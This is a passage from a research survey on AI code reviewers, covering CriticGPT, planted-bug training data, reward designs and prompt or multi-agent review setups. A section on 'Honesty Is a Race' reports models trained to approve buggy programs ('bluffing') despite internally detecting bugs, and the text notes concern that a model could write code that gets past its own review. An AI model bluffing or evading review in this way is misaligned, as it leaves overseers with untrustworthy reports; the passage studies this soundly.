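To make the critic more thorough again, OpenAI added a search step called Force Sampling Beam Search. A critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search makes the critic quote more passages than it otherwise would, and the reward model then chooses among the results:

1. The system starts a critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick out a passage and comment on it. It generates four versions.
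2. The reward model scores the versions, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The system adds another quotation marker to the end of both, which makes the critic look for a further problem, and generates four continuations of each.
4. It repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds.

The opening round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, so the total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. From all 28, the system picks the critique with the highest value of:

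reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

The length modifier is a number that OpenAI can set as it likes. It works as a bonus for each extra passage that the critic comments on. Suppose that the search has produced three critiques with these (invented) scores:

| Critique | Highlighted passages | Reward score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.3 |
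|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 1.9 |
| Long | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | **2.0** |

With a modifier of 0.1, the system chooses the short critique, which contains only the best-supported problems. At 0.3, it chooses the long one, although the reward model scores it lowest. The long critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs, and that models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones.

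The team tried four settings, averaging about two, three, four and five highlighted passages per critique. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the four-passage setting. Changing the setting requires no retraining, so the same critic can be cautious for one purpose and thorough for another. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more thorough, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's.

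McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings and train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the same group of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each program. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them.

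The comparison used two sets of programs. One contained bugs that contractors had planted, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The other contained mistakes ChatGPT had made that an earlier contractor had noticed and described. For both sets, the raters saw a description of the known bug, did not know who had written each critique, and never rated their own.

On the planted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more than the contractors did. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The margin was smaller on ChatGPT's own mistakes:

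| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often raters preferred it | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval. For CriticGPT's win rate against a contractor, the 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%. The lead is real but moderate, since the contractor's critique still won more than a third of the time.

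These percentages measure which critique raters liked better, not how many bugs each reviewer found. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but this means that another contractor preferred the assisted critique 60% of the time.

The choice of planted bugs probably made the test harder for AI reviewers than for people. Contractors had checked that an AI critic could miss each bug, which left out many that AI reviewers would easily find, but no similar check removed bugs that people would easily find. CriticGPT did have the advantage of training on the same kind of bug. But ordinary ChatGPT, without that training, still caught far more planted bugs than the contractors, so CriticGPT's training cannot be the main reason people lost.

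McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why. The most important reason they give is that the contractors wrote fewer comments. They also say that contractors sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, for example about a particular Python library, and that some of the bugs were hard to find. The first explanation is as much about effort or habit as ability. Contractors told to look for more problems might have done better, but the experiment didn't test that.

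### Nitpicks and invented bugs

Human reviewers' critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT's contained substantially fewer than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT's rate of these false alarms was still quite high.

One of CriticGPT's published critiques contains both a good catch and some weak complaints. A user had asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. This is a serious security defect, since a path in a folder such as `/safedir-private` would also pass. CriticGPT caught it and suggested a sound fix.

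CriticGPT then objected that the function opened files only for reading, and warned that this could "create unintended vulnerabilities". The user hadn't asked to write to files, and read-only access is usually safer. The critique ended by insisting that the author "must" address all the issues, though the researchers note that it overstates the severity of the other problems. A contractor who trusted the critique would fix a real security hole and perhaps also make a pointless or harmful change.

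The difference in false alarms between people and CriticGPT may be smaller per comment than per critique. The form recorded whether a critique contained at least one nitpick or fake problem, and a critique with more comments has more chances to contain one. If each comment had a 20% chance of being a nitpick, a critique with four comments would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. Part of the contractors' advantage therefore comes from writing fewer comments.

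CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than ChatGPT and made fewer trivial complaints. Training a general-purpose model on ratings that reward finding real bugs can therefore reduce its tendency to nitpick.

### Contractors and the critic together

OpenAI also had contractors write critiques with CriticGPT's help. Each contractor started from a critique CriticGPT had written, and could keep, delete or reword its comments and add new ones. They mostly kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded or added any, so they acted more as a filter than as a second reviewer.

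The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those of contractors working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the contractors' own. Without people, OpenAI could reduce false claims only by changing the length modifier, which also made the critic miss more real problems. The teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did at any setting that was similarly thorough.

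However, a team's critique was not clearly better overall than CriticGPT's alone. Raters preferred teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The contractors on teams removed some false claims but rarely pointed out bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

Contractors sometimes believed bugs the critic had invented, and OpenAI acknowledges that contractors made some rating mistakes after seeing them. Professional reviewers may also gain less from AI help than contractors do, as the later experiment with expert developers suggests.

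### Answers that people had called flawless

The researchers also tested whether CriticGPT could find mistakes that nobody had noticed. CriticGPT wrote one critique for each of a large number of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. If the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

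The test shows that an answer was much more likely to contain a serious mistake if the critic had reported a problem in it. This is impressive for a critic trained mainly on Python, and the team reports finding hundreds of errors this way. But it doesn't mean that the critic found four times as many mistakes as a second person would, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% comes from answers not selected this way. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, the confirmed mistakes would make up 6% of the total, the same share that a second contractor found without help.

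The other 76% of the reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so most were either false or about something minor. The 24% figure may be slightly too high, because some contractors may have accepted convincing but false criticisms.

In another experiment, an early version of CriticGPT, without the search step, did not significantly change contractors' accuracy on harder programming problems. The contractors saw two solutions to a competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which one worked without running the code. The researchers suspect an imbalance in computing effort, because they had sampled many ChatGPT answers to find pairs difficult enough to challenge people but gave the critic only one attempt at explaining each solution.

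### What the comparison leaves out

The answers with planted bugs were short. They averaged 396 tokens (words or parts of words), and 95% were no longer than 660, which is probably a few dozen lines of code. The critic saw one question and one answer, with no other files, so it never had to find a bug like the double discount in the online shop. McAleese and colleagues also did not investigate bugs spread over many lines.

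Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. OpenAI's newer reviewer can read the whole project and run code.

The human reviewers were not the best available. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could surely outperform the models, and describe the contractors as representative of those who rate ChatGPT's answers. The comparison therefore suits OpenAI's purpose, but it is weaker evidence of how the models compare with a maintainer who has worked on the same project for years, especially since a lack of specialised knowledge was one of the contractors' main weaknesses. The contractors also reviewed isolated answers, so they could not use knowledge of a project's history and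 conventions.

Both sets of programs contained known bugs. The raters recorded false claims about buggy code, but the main comparison did not measure how often CriticGPT or the paid reviewers would criticise a correct program. This matters because models often reject correct code when prompted to find faults.

The researchers also did not train a model on the contractors' ratings, so they did not test whether CriticGPT serves OpenAI's final goal of models that write better code. They assumed that models would improve if contractors caught more bugs. One reason they give for doubt is that a critic may remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce consistent biases of its own.

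### Are planted bugs like real ones?

The bugs that contractors planted to train CriticGPT were, on average, more severe than ChatGPT's own mistakes and harder for people to find. ChatGPT's mistakes were probably easier to find partly because the test included only those that a contractor had already noticed.

Before the search step, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic trained this way can become more precise by ignoring some real problems. The search step partly made up for this by making the critic comment on more passages.

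The researchers checked whether the planted bugs left obvious traces by training classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with a program. Smaller classifiers struggled. Larger ones did better, but in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics' written critiques still identified the planted bug about 54% of the time.

Bugs made by automatic editing can be too easy to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on code that describes computer chips. For each of 42 designs, he used a correct version, a version with a real mistake made by an AI code generator, and a version in which a program had changed a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out as a single wrong symbol, while an AI's own mistake is part of code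 that the AI wrote to look right. CriticGPT's contractors avoided much of this problem by choosing their bugs by hand and checking them against a critic.

AI models can also plant bugs that look natural. For the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), researchers used a language model to insert bugs and found no evidence that experts could reliably tell them from naturally occurring ones. Even if every planted bug is convincing, though, a training set could still leave out common types of mistake, which is the weakness McAleese and colleagues found in CriticGPT.

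McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could replace the contractors who plant bugs, since a model's subtle errors might be closer to the mistakes that ChatGPT really makes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, tried something similar with mathematical reasoning. They trained two copies of a small Qwen model against each other:

1. One copy, the "sneaky generator", takes a correct step from a solution and rewrites it with an error.
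2. Another model tries to finish the solution several times, both from the original step and from the altered one. The researchers keep the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one.
3. The other copy, the critic, judges the altered step. If it detects the error, it receives a reward of +1 and the generator receives −1. If the error fools it, the rewards are reversed.

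The check in the middle takes the place of CriticGPT's contractors, because it establishes that the error matters without asking anyone to judge it. The researchers also mixed correct steps into the critic's training, so a critic that objected to everything would lose rewards. During training, the critic's accuracy also improved outside the game, rising from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a test based on steps that people had labelled as right or wrong.

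Competition also seems to make planted errors harder to find. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) compares three ways of training a small model to write wrong answers to math problems. Other models corrected the answers most easily when the small model had trained without an opponent, and least easily when it had trained in a dialogue with a model that tried to diagnose its errors. Harder errors help training only if they resemble the mistakes a critic will meet in practice, and Leike warns in the same talk that making planted flaws natural is quite difficult.

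## How do later training methods reward real defects?

CriticGPT's training relied on bugs that contractors planted by hand. Later methods take their training signal from old review comments, the code changes that followed them, or a program that can check a claim.

### Cleaning up human comments

One widely used training set, CodeReviewer, pairs 117,739 fragments of changed code from GitHub projects with the comments people wrote on them. A model trained on these pairs learns to produce the comment when given the fragment, so if the comments are vague, it learns to write vague ones.

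Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, labelled 270 of these pairs by hand. They judged 98 (36%) to be noisy, meaning that the comment was unclear or asked for no change, such as "Why do we have this flag?" They then used language models to filter the pairs, keeping only those classified as valid. In the labelled sample, filtering with GPT-3.5 raised the share of valid comments from 64% to 85%, but it also removed 63% of the valid ones. On the full training set, it kept 39,625 pairs, about a third.

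The team trained review models on the full set, on the cleaned set, and on a random sample the same size as the cleaned set. They scored the models with BLEU-4, which measures how many word sequences a model's comment shares with the human comment. The better model scored 5.73 out of 100 after training on the full set, 6.04 after the cleaned set and 5.63 after the random sample. Cleaning therefore helped, but all three scores are very low. Two annotators also rated the models' comments on 100 code changes. Cleaning raised the average rating for information, meaning how much the comment helps the author revise the code, from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5. Relevance to the changed code rose from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3.

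Neither rating measures whether a comment is true. Liu and colleagues left out logical correctness because judging it often requires code beyond the change, so a precise, confident report of a bug that doesn't exist could get full marks. Their filter also keeps comments about style, since a clear request about documentation or naming conventions counts as valid. They found that cleaning makes comments more specific and slightly more like human ones, but they did not test the models on real defects.

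A language model can also rewrite weak comments. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) describes CuRev, a version of such a dataset in which a model dropped irrelevant comments and reworded the rest. The researchers tested CuRev by training models to write comments and revise code. They did not test whether those models could find known bugs. Better wording makes a comment easier to learn from, but it doesn't correct a false claim.

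A later study, *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the problem comes from what the model is shown. It examined 383 pairs from the same training set and found 184 (48%) unsuitable. In 98 of these the reviewer asked for no change, in 25 the comment was unclear, and in 61 the comment relied on information outside the fragment, such as another part of the file.

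Comments in the last group may be correct and important, but the model isn't shown the evidence for them. The researchers argue that it then learns to guess a review instead of inferring it from the code, which is a plausible source of hallucinated defects. But dropping these comments would also remove reports of real defects. The double discount in the online shop would be among the first to go, because the evidence for it is in other files. Showing the model more of the code would keep such comments in the training data and make them learnable.

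Sorting the pairs automatically remains difficult. Centellas-Claros and colleagues described their categories in the prompt, but this barely improved the results. With that prompt and the code fragment, GPT-4o-mini rejected 348 of the 383 pairs, although people had judged 199 of them suitable.

### Rewarding comments that lead to the right edit

A reward model can score a comment by its consequences instead of its wording. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, built a system called CoRAL on this idea. It uses two copies of CodeLlama-7B, a small open model for code, and 176,616 past reviews, each with the original code, a human comment and the author's revision:

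1. One copy learns to write review comments by imitating the human ones.
2. The other copy learns to revise code in response to a comment.
3. The first copy writes a new comment, and the second revises the code to follow it.
4. The system compares this revision with the one the real author made. The closer the match, the higher the reward for the comment.

The researchers also tried rewarding comments for being close in meaning to the human comment. Reinforcement learning improved the median BLEU score from 7.05 to 7.68 with that reward, and to 8.67 with the reward based on edits. OpenAI's o3-mini compared 1,000 pairs of comments and chose CoRAL's in 70% of them and the comment from the model trained only by imitation in 25%. It agreed with a person on 76 of the 100 pairs that both judged.

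The edit reward should discourage some hallucinated defects, because a false bug report usually leads to a change the author never made. But it also penalises a comment about a real bug that the human reviewer missed, since the author's revision leaves that bug in place. Most changes made during review concern maintainability, so most rewards probably go to maintainability comments. Nobody tested CoRAL on known bugs, so the evidence for it consists of similarity to human comments and the preferences of an LLM judge.

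### Training on one company's code

AI reviewers often lack knowledge of a project's conventions, and a company could try to supply it by training a model on its own reviews. Begolli, Aksoy and Neider (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review*, did this at Lovion, a German software company that works mainly in C#. They trained three small open models on a combination of 3,420 examples from Lovion and 15,689 public C# examples.

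Six of the company's engineers rated the resulting comments from 1 to 5. The table shows two of the models. One has the same name as the dataset, CodeReviewer, because the same researchers released them together.

| Model | BLEU-4 | Information | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer, before C# training | 5.32 | 3.60 | 3.20 |
| CodeReviewer, trained on English comments | 9.08 | 3.47 | 3.16 |
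| CodeReviewer, trained on English and German comments | 8.76 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| CodeLlama-7B, before C# training | 5.58 | 3.13 | 3.45 |
| CodeLlama-7B, trained on English comments | 8.08 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

The training made CodeLlama's comments more informative and relevant. CodeReviewer's BLEU score rose much more than CodeLlama's, but the engineers found its comments slightly worse than before. The version trained on both languages had the second-highest BLEU score in the table, yet the engineers gave its comments close to the lowest possible rating. Begolli and colleagues think CodeReviewer raised its score partly by copying habits common in the training comments, such as using emojis. These results are a strong reason to distrust small BLEU gains, including those from data cleaning and CoRAL.

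The human reviewers' comments were more informative and more relevant than the models' on all the pull requests compared. The models took under a minute per pull request, while people took five to seven. However, the same six engineers wrote the human comments and rated the models' output, so they may have favoured comments like their own. The comparison used 40 pull requests, and two senior engineers had judged that 20 of them needed a comment. It therefore tested the models on issues that experts considered real but that nobody had confirmed by running the code. The models were also small, and the researchers could not afford to include the strongest commercial ones.

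### Paying for claims that a test can check

A bug report becomes much easier to reward if it includes an input on which the program fails, because a computer can run the program and check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models this way. One of their examples is a function that should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression starting at *a* with step *d*:

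```python
# Correct version
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    return a + (n - 1) * d

# Buggy version
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    return a + (n - 2) * d
```

A model sees one version of a program and answers either "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample. For the input `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`, the correct version returns 9 and the buggy one returns 7, so the checker accepts it as a counterexample. Tests can't fully confirm the answer "correct", because a program may pass every test and still fail on an untried input. The researchers therefore rewarded "correct" without checking it, so a model earns the reward for calling a buggy program correct, just as it would if the tests had missed the bug.

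Suppose a model receives a reward of 0.3 for answering "correct", *r* for a valid counterexample, and 0 for anything else. If the program is buggy and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability *p*, reporting the bug earns *p* × *r* on average, which is better than answering "correct" when *p* × *r* is above 0.3. With *r* = 1, a model that succeeds 40% of the time earns 0.4 on average by reporting bugs. With *r* = 0.5, it earns only 0.2 and would do better to approve every program.

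### When the reward teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when a model answers "correct" on a buggy program. Their training algorithm, GRPO, generates eight answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that earn more than the group's average. Suppose the model that succeeds 40% of the time when *r* = 0.5 bluffs in four of its eight answers. The bluffs earn 0.3 each and the bug reports 0.2 on average, so the group's average is 0.25. Training therefore makes bluffs more likely and bug reports less likely, and it repeats this on every buggy program.

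The researchers describe each run by the ratio of *p* × *r* to the reward for "correct", using the success rate before training. They tested this rule on two code models, a logic task and school mathematics problems, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. The table shows results for a code model with three billion parameters, whose counterexamples were valid 73.5% of the time at the start. The rewards are scaled to match the 0.3 in the example.

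| Pay for a valid counterexample | Ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.95 | 3% or fewer | – |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | Fell almost to zero, then began to recover | – |
| 0.82 | 2 | At least 60% | 79% |
| 1.22 | 3 | 93% | 45% |

The simple rule predicts the first row but not the early fall in the second, where reporting bugs already earns more reward than bluffing. The fall happens because half of the training programs are correct. Each update that reinforces the answer "correct" on those programs also makes the model more likely to approve buggy ones. When the researchers trained the model only on buggy programs at the same ratio, it identified 92% of them after ten steps, compared with 26% in the mixed training. But after 30 steps, it no longer called any correct program correct.

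The last row shows the opposite mistake. Before training, the model called 80% of the correct programs correct, but after 100 steps at a ratio of 3, it called more than half of them buggy. A model learns to approve everything when the reward for bug reports is too small, and to raise false alarms when it is too large.

Checking also improves the model's bug reports during training, since only valid counterexamples earn the reward. On the logic task, all four runs at a ratio of 0.95 first fell towards bluffing and then recovered to 68–85% honest answers. When the researchers instead rewarded bug reports at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below a ratio of 1 collapsed into bluffing. They suggest starting with a large reward for valid reports and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs trained this way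 stayed at least 67% honest at a reward that made the untrained model fall to 4–15% honest.

The models that bluffed could still tell the two cases apart. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity on the logic task. In the versions of that model that later collapsed into bluffing, the same classifier still separated the two types of problem well, although the models' answers no longer did. An AI reviewer's approval may therefore reflect what its training rewarded more than what the model could detect.

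These experiments test whether a program behaves incorrectly, not whether a review resembles human comments. However, the faults are artificial, each made by a single change to a short function, and the researchers ran each code setting only once. Their checker compares the program with a correct version, which reviewers of new code do not have. It could not reward a comment about confusing design, because a confusing name, for example, does not make a program return wrong results.

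### Repairing the alleged defect

Another way to check a bug report is to fix the problem it describes and see whether the report still applies. Song, Haque and colleagues (2027) trained a filter on this principle in *CIVER*, a conference submission. They left the reviewer, GPT-5.6, unchanged and added small networks that learn to score each of its findings on several versions of the code.

Take the report that the shop's function applies the discount twice. The versions would be:

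- the original code;
- a targeted repair, in which the function returns the discounted total without changing the order;
- an unrelated edit somewhere else in the program;
- a rewrite that leaves the behaviour the same, such as renaming `calc`.

If the report is right, its score should fall after the targeted repair and stay the same after the other two changes. Training penalises the networks when this doesn't happen. If the code already guards against the alleged problem, adding another guard repairs nothing, so the score of a false report should hardly change.

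CIVER's networks estimate the score from numerical representations of the code and the comment, without running the repaired program to check that the bug is gone, so they can be wrong about a repair. On pairs of defective and repaired programs from a benchmark called SWE-Review-Bench, the filter scored the finding higher on the defective version 77% of the time according to the paper's summary, and 84% to 89% in its detailed results. Guessing would give 50%. In one of these tests, a plain classifier with no training on repairs reached 85%, compared with CIVER's 88%, so the repairs may add less than the headline results suggest.

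The gain on ordinary review findings was modest. On AACR-Bench, a collection of pull requests with expert-verified defects, CIVER raised the reviewer's precision from 72% to 77% and cut false alarms from 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request. Recall barely changed, falling from 58% to 57%.

Song and colleagues also measured how false reports affect a coding agent that acts on them. The agent solved 61% of 121 software issues with no review, 93% with an accurate review, and only 53% with a false one.

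### How OpenAI trained its deployed reviewer

OpenAI's account of the code reviewer in its Codex product is less detailed about the training but covers far more real work. Trębacz and colleagues chose to give up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make only comments with a high value on this formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

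The formula changes the incentives in the double-discount example. Suppose fixing the bug before release would save 120 minutes of work, checking the report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. A report with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 × 120 − 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 19 minutes. A correct comment about the function's name that saves one minute and takes two to consider is worth −1 minute. The reviewer should therefore report the possible bug and leave out the name. A reviewer scored on its acceptance rate would do the opposite. At a 10% chance of being right, the bug report is worth −7 minutes, and the reviewer should investigate further or say nothing.

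Trębacz and colleagues also note that a correct remark about a typo in someone's private notebook may not be worth making. They trained a version of GPT-5 to improve the ratio of useful to useless comments. When people rated its reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects, its comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of GPT-5 with a standard prompt and only the diff. Some of the improvement came from access to the whole project and the ability to run code, and training added to it.

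When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses a different checker from the one it uses for code review. The training checker can be oversensitive, because a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone, while missing a bug rewards the model for bad code. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to work out what the author intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker for both training and review could fail at both.

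The reviewer examines every pull request inside OpenAI, and authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. That is close to the 56.5% adoption rate for human suggestions on GitHub, though OpenAI's engineers were using their own company's product, and the 52.7% includes any related change. The reviewer's rate was 53% on code written by people and 46% on code that Codex wrote by itself.

OpenAI also tested recall on real issues in its own code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The test therefore cannot reveal bugs that both generations of reviewer miss. The newer reviewer found more of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. The company is watching for signs that the model has learned to write code that gets past its own review.

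## Which prompts and system designs bring out real defects?

A team that cannot train its own AI reviewer can still change the reviewer's instructions, the material it sees, how many times it runs, and which of its comments reach the author. CRBugBench offers the best evidence on several of these choices, because Yang, He and colleagues tested them on the same 1,000 known bugs.

### Asking for more comments

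Copilot's standard review prompt, the default in CRBugBench, encourages the reviewer to report only important findings. The researchers compared it with a "comprehensive" prompt, which asks the reviewer to report more findings and then rank them by severity. The figures below average the results for bugs that people caught and bugs that escaped.

| Model | Comments per review: standard | Comprehensive | Bugs found in top five comments: standard | Comprehensive | Cost per review: standard | Comprehensive |
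|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 71.9% | 71.2% | $2.97 | $3.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 58.3% | 64.1% | $1.76 | $1.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 4.6 | 57.3% | 62.7% | $1.77 | $1.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 55.6% | 60.2% | $2.10 | $1.90 |

The paper's headline result, a gain of 5.8 percentage points at 10% higher cost, comes from Opus 4.8. The two GPT models gained about five points, and their reviews became about 10% cheaper. Opus 5 gained nothing, perhaps because it already wrote six comments per review with the standard prompt. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that training gradually builds in the behaviour that prompts used to encourage. A team should therefore retest its prompt whenever it changes models.

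With the comprehensive prompt, which the paper also calls "exploration-nudging", the models seem to have reported more rather than explored more. GPT-5.6 Sol read about a quarter less text than with the standard prompt and wrote 42% more, while Opus 4.8 read the same amount and wrote 16% more. The amount of text read is only a rough measure of exploration, since it includes text that the model rereads at each step. Still, the models probably noticed some of the extra bugs with the standard prompt too, but didn't report them.

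The extra comments take time to read. In 100 reviews, the comprehensive prompt made Opus 4.8 write about 190 more comments, and about 7 more of the known bugs appeared among its top ten comments. Opus 5 wrote about 380 more comments and found between one and two more known bugs. Nobody checked whether the other comments were useful.

### Why ranking works better than early silence

Suppose a reviewer finds three possible problems in the online shop's discount function. It rates the double discount as 30% likely to be real. It also finds that the function allows discounts above 100%, which may be deliberate, and that the name `calc` is unhelpful. If the prompt asks only for problems that are certain and important, the reviewer may drop all three and approve the function. If the prompt asks for every problem in order of severity, the double discount comes first, and someone can check whether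 other code calls the function.

If a reviewer ranks its comments well, a long review starts with the same comments as a short one. A reader who stops after three comments loses nothing, and one who continues may find a bug that the short review would have omitted. Writing a short review also forces the reviewer to decide what to leave out while it is still uncertain, whereas the author or a later checking step can filter the comments with more information.

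The argument depends on the ranking of comments, which was good in CRBugBench. When a review named the known bug, it did so in its first three comments 89% of the time. For each of the four models, the comprehensive prompt changed how often the first comment named the bug by at most 1.2 points.

With the comprehensive prompt, Opus 5 named more of the escaped bugs in its top ten comments (70.2%, up from 68.6%) but fewer in its top five (62.4%, down from 64.2%). The extra comments apparently pushed a few real bugs down the list, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Ranking by severity does not remove false alarms, so a mistaken report of a double charge would come above a correct report of a minor bug.

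The number of comments an AI reviewer writes depends largely on how it is configured. In CRBugBench, changing only the prompt raised the number by 46% to 69%. In the tests on scientific papers, GPT-5.4 wrote twice as many criticisms when its limit rose from 5 to 15, and CriticGPT's length modifier controlled how many passages it commented on. The model matters too, since Opus 5 wrote more than twice as many comments as GPT-5.5 with the same standard prompt. But a team whose reviewer writes too many or too few comments can often fix this without replacing the model.

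### More effort or more reviewers

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering. Yang, He and colleagues varied it for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model. Luna found about 36% of the bugs at the lowest setting and about 57% at the highest, which cost 23 times as much. At "xhigh", one step below the highest and the setting used for the main comparison, Luna found 55.9% for about $0.62 per review. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol found slightly more, 57.3%, for $1.77.

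The researchers also tested multi-agent designs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some, a coordinating agent collected independent reviews of the same change and merged them into one list. In another, the coordinator split the work into directions and sent a sub-agent to explore each one.

| Design, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Bugs found in top five comments | Comments | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, standard prompt | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 | 4 |
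| One review, comprehensive prompt | 62.7% | 4.6 | $1.59 | 7 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 59.6% | 3.6 | $3.62 | 11 |
| Three reviews merged | 60.8% | 3.9 | $6.31 | 17 |
| Three reviews from different models merged | 59.8% | 3.4 | $6.24 | 19 |
| Five reviews merged | 62.0% | 4.1 | $9.77 | 25 |
| Sub-agents | 58.5% | 3.6 | $6.44 | 10 |

Of the designs with several agents, merging five reviews worked best, gaining 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost. The paper's summary compares this with the 5.8 points gained from the prompt, but that figure comes from a different model. The table allows a fairer comparison, in which one comprehensive review still found slightly more bugs than five merged ones, for about a sixth of the price.

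The merging step may explain why the extra reviews added so little. Five reviews of the usual length contain about 16 comments, but the final list had only 4. Many of the missing comments were presumably duplicates, but the coordinator may also have dropped correct ones that appeared in only one review.

The sub-agents found 6.0 points more of the escaped bugs but 3.7 points fewer of the bugs that people had caught. Searching in separate directions may help with hidden bugs and distract from obvious ones, but the study didn't test this explanation.

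Some products add agents automatically. When Yang, He and colleagues ran Opus 5 in Claude Code instead of Copilot, the model started an average of 9 sub-agents per review, compared with none in Copilot. The cost rose sharply, and overall Copilot did better than Claude Code.

### A second pass over the first review

Pereira and colleagues tested a self-reflection design in both versions of CR-Bench. A model reviews the pull request, then receives its own comments with instructions to improve them. The instructions tell the model that it has probably missed important bugs and add, "When in doubt, KEEP the issue," so this second pass is mainly another way of asking for more comments.

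In the March 2026 version, self-reflection increased the number of bugs found but lowered the share of comments that were useful. In the November version, it improved both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge for all the figures below.

| Version | Model | Known bugs found: one pass | With self-reflection | Useful comments: one pass | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 32.8% | 83.6% | 66.1% |
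| March | GPT-5-mini | 18.4% | 27.6% | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| November | GPT-5.2 | 26.4% | 32.2% | 81.7% | 89.5% |
| November | GPT-5-mini | 21.3% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 78.5% |

The two versions report consistent results on detection and on the usefulness of a single pass. Their results differ only on the usefulness of comments after self-reflection, and the November paper does not explain the difference.

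The change in the judge's prompt does not easily explain the reversal. In March, the judge had to call a comment noise if it was incorrect, irrelevant or not actionable. In November, it had to do so only if the comment was really annoying or unhelpful, but this more generous wording did not raise the scores for a single pass. Pereira and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt in November, and GPT-5.2's usefulness still rose with self-reflection, from 38.2% to 50.7%.

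The reviews themselves are a more likely explanation. The March figures imply that GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,100 comments with self-reflection, but the November paper gives about 1,600 for the same model, design and number of pull requests, so the researchers must have generated new reviews. The November instructions also tell the model to look for failures caused by interactions between changed lines and not to repeat issues already listed. The March instructions, as printed, include neither request.

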